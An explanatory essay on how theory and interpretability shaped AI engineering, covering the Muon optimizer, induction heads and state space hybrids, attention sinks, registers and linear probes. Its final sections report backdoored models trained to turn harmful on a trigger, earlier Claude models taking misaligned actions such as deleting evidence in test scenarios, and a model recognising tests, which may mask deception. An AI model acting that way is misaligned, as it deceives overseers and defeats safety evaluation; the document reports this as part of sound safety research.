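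### Steps that respect the matrix

A layer uses its weights together, as a matrix that turns an input vector into an output vector, but Adam sets the step for each weight separately. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta and colleagues at Google published in 2018, and Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, compute each step for the matrix as a whole.

Every matrix G has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it maps to mutually perpendicular output directions, stretching each by a factor called a singular value. This is written G = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the singular values. The largest singular value, called the spectral norm, is the most that G can stretch any input.

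Now let G be the gradient for a layer. A small change Δ to the weights changes the loss by roughly ⟨G, Δ⟩, which means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up. The steepest step is the one that lowers the loss most for its size, so it depends on how we measure size. If we use the square root of the sum of squared entries, we get ordinary gradient descent. If we limit the spectral norm to η, we limit how much the step can change the layer's output for any input of a given length, and the answer is different. We can write

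⟨G, Δ⟩ = σ₁(u₁ · Δv₁) + σ₂(u₂ · Δv₂) + …

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of G, and the u's and v's are its output and input directions. Δ can't stretch any v by more than η, so no bracket can go below −η. The step Δ = −ηUVᵀ makes every bracket exactly −η, and no allowed step can do better. It keeps the directions of the gradient but gives them all the same singular value. Since the limit applies to each direction separately, there is nothing to gain by taking a smaller step in the weak ones.

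A gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 9 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent would change the layer's response to the first input nine times as much as its response to the second. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, here in the same direction, so it doesn't change the response to (1, −1). UVᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so using it as the update changes both responses by the same amount.

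With the spectral norm limited to η, the equalised step lowers the loss by about 10η, compared with 9.1η for a gradient step and 9η for Adam's step. The difference is small because there is only one weak direction. For a gradient with one singular value of 100 and 999 of 1, the equalised step lowers the loss by 1,099η and the gradient step by about 110η. Whether this helps in practice depends on whether the weak directions contain something worth learning or mostly noise, which can't be determined from the algebra.

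### Equalising a matrix cheaply

At every step, Shampoo adds GGᵀ to a running total L and GᵀG to a running total R, where G is the current gradient, and changes the weights by −η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4). If L and R included only the current gradient, L^(−1/4) and R^(−1/4) would each divide the singular values of G by their square roots. Together they would divide each singular value by itself, leaving UVᵀ, where U and V contain the singular vectors of G. For large matrices, computing these roots takes a lot of computation, as does computing U and V directly.

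Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, something GPUs do very quickly. The simplest version divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats

X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

The product XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, with each singular value cubed. Replacing X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX therefore changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves values between 0 and 1 towards 1. Small values grow by only about half at each step. Muon instead uses a tuned formula, 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵, which more than triples them. The singular values then never settle at 1, but *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials* (2025) gives a final range of about 0.7 to 1.2, which doesn't seem to harm training in small models.

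For the two-by-two example, the singular values change as follows:

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient | 9 | 1 |
| After dividing by its overall size | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| After five steps of the simple formula | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| After five steps of Muon's formula | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Muon applies this to a running average of recent gradients. Engineers use it only for the matrices inside the network and train the rest, such as the token vectors, with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay.

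### How much faster Muon is

The Muon optimizer came out of a "speedrun", an online contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it needs at least 23% less training data for the same result, while adding less than 3% to the running time. It improved the speedrun record by a factor of 1.35 and cut the record for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6.

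Researchers at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, later tested Muon at larger scale and reported in 2025 that it needed about half as much computation as AdamW to train language models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a version of Muon, and *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists GLM-4.5 as another model trained with Muon.

Independent comparisons found much smaller gains. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned ten optimizers with equal care for *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). Optimizers that work on whole matrices did best, but their speedup over AdamW shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier studies had often compared a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one. Correcting only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training about twice as fast on small models, a gain as large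 as those claimed for new methods.

Wen and colleagues also found that Muon performed worse than Soap and Kron, two relatives of Shampoo, when models trained on at least eight times as much data as Chinchilla's ratio recommends. This matters because companies now train many models on far more data than that ratio recommends.

Another problem is counting steps instead of time. Lingle gave both optimizers the same number of steps in *AdamW or Muon?*, then pointed out in a follow-up that this favors Muon, whose steps take longer. If Muon needed 10% fewer steps and each took 10% longer, it would save almost no time. The extra time per step can be substantial for large models, because training splits each matrix among many machines and Muon's iterations need the whole matrix. Engineers have been reducing it. *Turbo-Muon* leaves out one of the five iterations, which shortens training by up to 4%,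 and *Gram Newton-Schulz* makes the iterations up to twice as fast.

On a training run that costs $10 million, a 1.1-fold speed-up saves about $0.9 million and a twofold speed-up saves $5 million. The controlled comparison is more convincing than the developers' own figures, but it only tested models up to 1.2 billion parameters. Companies training models hundreds of times larger switched to Muon, which they would have had little reason to do if the gain had kept shrinking. Their choice is decent evidence that Muon still helps at that scale, though not of how much.

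### Whether theory produced Muon

Simon and colleagues count "theoretically motivated optimizers" among the early practical returns on deep learning theory. Shampoo is a fair example, though people now explain it with a different theory from the one that led to it. Gupta's team developed it by extending AdaGrad, an optimizer designed for convex losses. Shampoo still worked on neural networks, and a variant won one track of AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition for training algorithms.

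David Carlson and colleagues had proposed spectral-norm steps by 2015, before Shampoo or Muon existed, but few people used them. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse proved that Shampoo without its running totals takes the steepest step under the spectral norm. The computationally intensive part of Shampoo could therefore be dropped and UVᵀ computed directly. Both men helped develop Muon, which appeared within months, so its designers almost certainly drew on the theory. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks, now includes Muon, and one of its options for scaling the steps comes from Bernstein's derivation. Theorists have also used the spectral norm to work out how Muon's learning rate should change with a network's size.

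The rest came from trial and error. Muon, for example, equalises a running average of gradients, and *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) lists the lack of a theory of such averages as a limitation of the steepest-descent framework. Jordan, who is dismissive of optimizer papers, said "I only trust speedruns" (quoted by varunneal). Proofs that Muon converges came after it had already succeeded. *A Note on the Convergence of Muon* (Li and Hong, 2025) gave an early one, and *Convergence of Muon with Newton-Schulz* (Kim and Oh) later showed that a few rough iterations do as well as exact equalising, up to a constant factor.

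The spectral norm may not fully explain why Muon works. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) compared fully equalising the singular values with only narrowing the gaps between them, and found that full equalising was crucial for stable training when the steps came from averaged gradients alone. This fits the theory, but *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that an optimizer's accuracy in following the steepest spectral step doesn't fully account for its performance. As with μP, engineers may have got a good method from an explanation that is only partly right.

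Everyone involved wanted a better optimizer, so this was an indirect return only on the older mathematics of matrices. It is harder to say whether engineers would have found Muon without the theory. They already had Shampoo, and somebody looking for a version that needed fewer computing resources might have dropped the running totals to see what happened. In a 2026 experiment that hints at what search alone can do, Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on the same speedrun and logged about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning optimizers and combining known tricks, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. They already had Muon, though, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have invented it.

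## Discoveries inside trained networks that changed their design

Diffusion models and Muon began with mathematics, but other improvements began when researchers looked inside a trained network and noticed something unexpected. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at New York University, developed a way to show which patterns in a photograph activate a given unit. They tried it on AlexNet, which had won the previous year's ImageNet image-recognition contest. Many units in its first layer responded only to very fine or very coarse detail, and its second layer contained artefacts because the first layer sampled the image only at every fourth pixel. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first layer's filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and sampled at every second pixel. The correct label was then missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5% of images, down from 18.2%.

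They wanted a better classifier as well as an explanation, so this was a direct return. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, lists it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) among the clear cases of interpretability leading to improvements. The list also includes the discovery of induction heads, which is a better candidate for an indirect return.

### How an induction head works

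Transformers usually predict the end of a long text better than the beginning, because they can use what came earlier. This is called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that much of it might come from one simple mechanism, which their group at Anthropic had found in very small transformers the year before.

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

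1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the final "cat" into a query that matches any token whose predecessor was "cat". The best match is "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which makes "sat" the likelier next word.

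Without the first step, the final "cat" could find the first "cat", but the first one's vector would contain nothing about the word that followed, because each token can receive information only from earlier ones. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including an invented name that never appeared in training.

To detect these heads, researchers feed a model random tokens, repeat the sequence, and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B gave at least 30% of their attention to that token, and that some gave up to 98%.

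Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning improved suddenly early on, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the team called its case preliminary.

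### A test for cheaper alternatives

Attention is expensive on long texts because the model has to store the key and value of every earlier token. A state space model stores a summary of fixed size instead, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

Here h_t is the state after t tokens, x_t is the new input, and A and B are matrices learned in training. By 2022 these models did well on audio but lagged behind transformers on text.

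Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests to find out why. In the first, named after the induction head, the model reads random letters, one of which follows a special marker, and has to produce that letter when the marker appears again. The second, associative recall, uses several letter-number pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. They chose these tests because Olsson's team had linked them to in-context learning. The table gives the scores of two-layer models, in per cent.

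| | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that two existing state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, lacked the ability to recall what followed a particular token and to compare tokens in different places. They designed H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the last few tokens, and another stores information for the rest of the text. If a text contains "a" followed by 2, H3 still holds the "a" when the 2 arrives, and a multiplication lets the 2 into long-term storage only because of that "a". When "a" appears again, a second multiplication releases the 2.

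On ordinary text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for Gated State Spaces. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) An H3 hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so the layer designed for recall added very little once a model had some real attention.

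Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*, using tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Their layer, Hyena, alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which add up earlier inputs using weights that depend only on how far back each input is. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) using about a fifth less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena layers ran about 100 times as fast as attention.

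### Passing the test without having the ability

Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models of several designs and found that H3 and Hyena were not good at recall in real text, although they could solve recall tests almost perfectly. The team picked out tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as the surname "Rice" after a second "Tim". These made up 6.4% of tokens but accounted, on average, for 82% of the difference in quality between attention and the convolution-based designs. At around 360 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 3.83 on these tokens, against 1.98 for attention, while the two were nearly equal on all other tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters recalled better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

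The old tests were too easy. Each text had only one question, always in the same position, and the vocabulary was very small. Real text requires many recalls over varying distances. A trained convolution applies the same weights to every text, so it can't adjust when a pair is nine tokens back in one text and 200 in another. *Zoology* therefore proposed a harder test, with many queries and a large vocabulary. Adding a small amount of input-dependent attention where pairs repeated closed nearly all of the gap.

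Mamba, published the same month, took a different approach to the problem. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that older state space models fail because they apply the same A and B to every token and so can't choose what to remember. They used the induction test and another called selective copying, in which the model must repeat a few important tokens scattered among filler. Their solution was to let the update depend on the token. In the simplest case it becomes

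h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. Suppose g is always 0.1 and 20 filler tokens follow an important one. Then only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the stored information is left. If g falls to 0 on filler, all of it remains.

Mamba solved the induction test on sequences of more than a million tokens. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test requires the model to hold one item for a long time rather than many items at once. On real text, a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

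### More memory, more recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) also proved, in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, that a model that reads a text once, whatever its design, needs a state that grows in proportion to the text's length to solve the many-query test. With a smaller state, it cannot store all the pairs.

The Based architecture combines exact attention over a short window, such as the last 64 tokens, with linear attention over the whole text. Ordinary attention gives a token a weight of e^s, where s is its score. Based replaces this with 1 + s + s²/2, the first three terms of the series for e^s. The model can then split each weight into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key, and store only a running total of the products of keys and values.

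The approximation makes attention less sharp. If one matching token scores 5 and 100 others score 0, the exact formula gives the match a weight of 148 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the match gets 60% of the attention. The approximation gives the match a weight of only 18.5, which reduces its share to 16%. The window of exact attention partly compensates by handling precise comparisons between nearby tokens.

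| Models with about 1.3 billion parameters | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Extracting facts from web pages (%) | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Extracting facts from FDA documents (%) | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

The Based architecture recalled more than Mamba at nearly the same speed, but both were far behind the transformer on the FDA documents, even though all three had similar perplexities. Someone choosing an architecture by perplexity alone would have missed this large weakness.

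### How each design recalls

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to study how models get their answers on recall tasks, which a recall score doesn't reveal. They trained small two-layer models on associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At the largest width, attention gave the right answer a probability of 100%, Based 99%, Mamba 90%, DeltaNet (another linear-attention design) 85% and Hyena 30%. H3, which had scored 99.8% on the easy version of the task, never got above 2%.

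The team then tested where the models stored information by copying internal vectors from one run to another. In the text "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3, and the model can no longer give it if the first C is replaced with another letter. The test copies one vector from the run on the original text into the run on the altered text. If copying the vector at the "3" restores the answer, the model must have stored the fact that C came before the 3 at that position, as a pair of induction heads would.

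Attention and Based worked this way. In Mamba and DeltaNet, copying the vector at the 3 had no effect. The models usually recovered the answer only when the researchers restored the vector at the final C after the first layer, so a single layer must have computed the answer.

Mamba's layers contain a short convolution, which blends each token with the three before it. When Aryaman Arora's team removed it, Mamba failed to learn recall at all. Mamba also failed with a convolution that covered only one token, but two tokens were enough. The researchers found that the convolution carried information about each key forward, usually to the token just after its value, and the rest of the layer then retrieved it. This is roughly what the first head in an induction pair does.

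Olsson's group had already seen something similar in one-layer transformers. These normally can't form induction heads, but they can if each key includes a bit of the previous token's key, which amounts to a two-token convolution.

A short convolution isn't enough by itself, since Hyena has one too. It also isn't always necessary. Mamba did best of the designs on a second task, where a key and its value could be several tokens apart. It still learned this task without its convolution, by developing a two-layer mechanism much like an induction pair. These were tiny models on artificial tasks, so large models may not work the same way.

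### Hybrids in use in 2026

H3, Hyena and Based did not replace attention, but hybrids that combine attention with other layers have become common. Sebastian Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution*, which covers openly released models, lists 15 that combine attention with DeltaNet or similar layers, including Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash. Another seven use Mamba-2 or other recurrent layers. These 22 models are still a minority of the list.

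Most layers in these hybrids are usually the kind that needs fewer computing resources. According to Raschka's *hybrid attention*, the largest Qwen3.5 model has 60 layers and uses attention in every fourth one. IBM's Granite 4.0 consists mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer, and in IBM's *Hybrid thinking* a product manager says this reduces memory use by up to 70%. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, has released small hybrids for other researchers to study, most recently the five models in *Introducing Olmicro* (2026).

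A version of Qwen3.8 released in November 2026 saves memory by using DeltaNet in 48 of its 64 layers and attention in the other 16, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The model stores 64 kibibytes of keys and values per token, so a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest it accepts, takes 16 gibibytes. If the DeltaNet layers used the same kind of attention as the other 16, the text would take 64 gibibytes.

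### How much credit interpretability deserves for the hybrids

Olsson's group wanted to reverse-engineer language models to make them safer, not to find more efficient architectures, so the use of their work in architecture design was unplanned. Engineers clearly drew on it, since the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers all cite it as a reason for their choice of tests. Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), a blog post from the Stanford laboratory behind H3 and Hyena, says that Hyena "would not have been possible without" several lines of research, including mechanistic studies of transformers. But researchers are often generous in their thanks, and the same sentence credits earlier long-sequence models, which supplied most of the design.

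Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, doubts that interpretability deserves much of the credit. In a debate about whether to publish such findings, Chan argued that testing models on toy tasks was not new, and that designs inspired by interpretability had not lasted once models grew larger.

Chan is right about the tests. Neural network researchers had used associative recall since at least 2014, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Anybody could have tried it on a state space model. The induction-head work added a reason to think that such a simple test mattered for language, and the *Zoology* measurements later showed that it did.

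The claim that nothing lasted was fair in early 2023 but is less fair now. Commercial models use descendants of Mamba. After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability can speed up AI progress. The recall tests are also still in use. For example, Moonshot tested its Kimi Linear design on the many-query version.

DeltaNet's main idea, erasing the old value stored under a key before writing a new one, predates the first description of induction heads. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it for language models in early 2021. The short convolution is a more plausible link between induction heads and later designs, since H3 included one to improve recall, Mamba built on H3, and the DeltaNet layers in Qwen's models also have one. But in 2021 David So and colleagues at Google ran an automated search for better transformers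 that made no use of the idea of induction heads, and one of the two most useful changes it found was adding short convolutions to the queries, keys and values.

Interpretability probably helped a few researchers work on the right weakness sooner, but engineers would most likely have had hybrids by now without it. Attention's heavy use of compute gave them a strong reason to keep looking for alternatives, and H3's results showed that adding two attention layers fixed most of the problem, whichever lower-compute layer surrounded them.

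### Attention sinks

Other discoveries began with an apparent fault. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, at MIT, Meta and elsewhere, wanted a chatbot to run indefinitely in a fixed amount of memory. Keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens worked until the first tokens dropped out, when the model began producing nonsense. On a long book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose above 5,000. When the team kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.4. The content of those four hardly mattered, since line breaks worked almost as well.

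Many heads gave most of their attention to the first token, whatever it was. Xiao's team called such tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes each head's attention weights add up to one. If a head attends to earlier mentions of a name, for example, there are often none, but its attention still has to go somewhere. During training, many heads learn to send it to a token that is always available and whose value vector is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing.

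Suppose an attention head compares its query with four tokens, none of which is relevant, and each scores −2. Softmax exponentiates each score, giving e^(−2), or 0.135, and divides by the total, so each token gets a weight of 25%. The weights would be the same if every token scored −20, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head then adds the average of four irrelevant vectors to the current token.

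A learned sink adds an extra score that belongs to no token and has no value vector. If its score is 2, its weight is e², or 7.39. The four tokens have a combined weight of 0.54, so they get about 7% of the attention. The other 93% goes to the sink and adds nothing to the output. If one token is then relevant and scores 6, its weight is 403 and it gets 98% of the attention, so the sink takes very little from a relevant token.

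OpenAI put a learned sink in every attention head of gpt-oss, the pair of open models it released in August 2025. In the documentation, OpenAI compares the design to attention sinks and to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Evan Miller to add 1 to the total that softmax divides by. Miller's change is the same as a sink with a fixed score of 0, which would leave the four tokens in the example with a total of 35% of the attention. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of its models with and without sinks.

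Xiaomi tested learned attention sinks in MiMo-V2-Flash, where most layers look back only 128 tokens. The first token soon falls outside this window, so attention heads can't use it as a natural sink. Xiaomi found that the short window lowered test scores and that learned sinks restored them to about the level of full attention.

### Outliers and low-precision arithmetic

Attention sinks are closely tied to "massive activations", which Mingjie Sun and colleagues described in 2024. These are a few values inside a language model that can be 100,000 times larger than the typical one. They appear mostly at the first token and at a few others, such as the first full stop, and attention heads then concentrate on those tokens. Setting the massive activations to zero ruined the model, but setting them to their average did no harm, which suggests that they act as constants and carry no information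 about the text.

Large activations are a problem for engineers who want to run models cheaply. To save memory, engineers often store numbers as 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, with the scale chosen so that the largest number just fits. If the largest activation is 3, neighbouring levels are 0.024 apart. A single outlier of 60 widens the gap to 0.47, and every activation smaller in magnitude than about 0.24 rounds to zero.

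Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2022 that outlier values affect every layer once a model has about 6.7 billion parameters. They kept the few affected dimensions in 16-bit arithmetic and converted the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits. This roughly halved the memory needed for models with up to 175 billion parameters, without a measurable loss of quality.

That works around the outliers without preventing them. The next year, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm traced many of them to attention heads that had learned to have almost no effect. Softmax never gives a token exactly zero attention. Getting close to zero requires scores that are far apart, so training keeps increasing the scores, and large scores require large activations. The team tried multiplying each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, which could bring the output close to zero without extreme scores.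 When they converted an ordinary BERT model to 8 bits, its perplexity rose from about 4.5 to more than 1,000. With gates, it rose only to about 4.7.

Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar design in 2025, when Zihan Qiu and colleagues compared some 30 ways of adding gates to attention, mainly to see which improved the model. The best multiplied each head's output by gates computed from the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on the MMLU exam by about two points. The first token's share of attention fell from 47% to 5%, and the massive activations largely disappeared. Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 both use this gated attention.

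Attention sinks may not have been a fault. Federico Barbero and colleagues argued in 2025 that they are useful in deep models because they stop tokens from blending together layer after layer. But that usefulness is also a reason to give a model a proper way to switch a head off without using a real token.

Unlike Olsson's group, most of the people who found these anomalies had a practical problem to solve. Xiao's team wanted longer conversations, and Dettmers and Bondarenko wanted smaller models, so their returns were direct. Sun's study is the closest to basic research. In one of its experiments, about a year and a half before gpt-oss, small models trained with extra constants in their attention layers developed no massive activations. But Miller had already proposed a simpler version after reading about outliers and thinking about the softmax formula, and Qiu's team could have picked the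 best gate from its test scores alone. Research on sinks explained why these changes helped, but engineers could have found at least some of them without it.

### Registers in vision models

Vision transformers cut an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues, at Meta and the French institute Inria, noticed bright specks in the attention maps of DINOv2, Meta's general-purpose vision model. The specks fell on featureless areas such as sky or plain walls. About 2% of the patches had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others.

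The team trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from these vectors. The probes recovered very little about the patch itself, such as its position or colours, but they identified the subject of the whole image better than they could from an ordinary patch. The network had apparently learned to overwrite patches that contained little information and use them as scratch space for facts about the whole image.

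Darcet's team removed the specks by adding four blank tokens, called registers, which belong to no part of the image and which engineers discard at the end. This increased computation by less than 2%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but the specks had badly disrupted methods that find objects from the model's patch vectors. On one standard set of photographs, the success rate of one such method rose from 35% to 55%. Meta released new versions of DINOv2 with registers and included registers in its successor, DINOv3, in 2025.

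Adding trained registers requires retraining the model, which is expensive. In 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues at Berkeley traced the specks to a small set of units. Knowing which units were responsible let them clean up existing models without changing any weights. They redirected those units' large activations to one extra, untrained token while the model was running, and the results came close to those of models trained with registers.

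## Interpretability tools in testing, monitoring and training

Jiang's team repaired vision models by changing their activations at run time, not their weights. Developers of language models now read or change activations to catch misuse, check their safety tests and, mostly in experiments so far, guide training. Several of these tools began as ways to find out what a network's layers represent.

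### Linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the vector of activations, w holds the weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the constant is −1. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 62%.

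To train a probe that detects harmful requests, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record its activations, and use gradient descent to adjust the probe's weights and bias, leaving the model unchanged.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes in 2016 to study how information builds up from layer to layer in image classifiers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of similar studies up to 2019, which tested whether a language model's activations contained information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. The researchers were not trying to build products from the results.

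Probes add little computation because they read activations that the model has already computed to write its reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

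### Probes as misuse classifiers

AI companies try to stop people from using their models to make weapons or attack computer systems. One method is to have a second language model read each conversation and block the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this type, which increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

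In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early test of an approach that needs less compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a text classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. To work as a safeguard, a probe has to score every token as the model writes, and a single odd token can set it off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the pre-sigmoid scores over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe isn't triggered.

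They also changed the loss to give more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most suspicious. Each training conversation has only one label, so if two conversations begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on the harmless shared beginning. With the new loss, that beginning hardly counts.

In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a text classifier. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to block the reply. The table compares this system with three that use only text classifiers.

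| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused (%) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

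Adding the probe cut computation by a factor of about eight. The two-stage text system had already cut it by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and better software, so the total saving over the single classifier is fortyfold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the probe system uses about 1% as much computation as the model itself. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals compared with the original system, though most of that drop came before the probe was added. The probe system refuses about 500 ordinary requests per million, slightly more than the two-stage text system's 360.

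It is also unclear whether the probe made the safeguard harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. We would expect 1.7 in that many attempts at the two-stage text system's rate, so finding only one could easily be luck. Better evidence comes from a fixed set of recorded attacks, on which a probe and a text classifier together did much better than either alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers.

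Google has had a similar experience with detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts. The probe averaged its scores over the whole text, so a short request barely changed the result. If 100 tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is still −0.999. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which would be 5 here. It missed only 3% of these attacks. Using the highest score risks false alarms, because a long text has many stretches that could score high by mistake. One related design flagged 82% of harmless long texts.

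Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The preferred probe scored 2.6%, the ordinary linear probe 6.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same requests, 2.0%. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. Consulting Flash on the 8% of requests where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Probes did worse on disguised requests written by another model, of which the preferred probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Google nevertheless put probes into Gemini, drawing on the lessons of this study.

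Other comparisons have favoured probes more clearly. In preliminary tests for *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on a 27-billion-parameter model outperformed three commercial language models used as monitors. Which method does better probably depends on how closely the attacks resemble the probe's training data, since a language model used as a monitor can also draw on its broader training.

Researchers can also use probes to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tested probes on models that colleagues had trained to turn harmful when a trigger appeared. They built a probe from a model's activations on generic exchanges, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no. Given a random harmful case and a random normal case, the probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99% of the time. But behaviour that researchers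 have trained into a model may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops by itself.

### Steering and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs:

x_new = x − c · v

where v is the direction and c sets the strength. Researchers can find a direction by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

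Anthropic used steering in 2025 to check a suspiciously good test result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it tested the model on 100 invented scenarios that offered an opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as deleting evidence. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had taken such misaligned actions in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in more than 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

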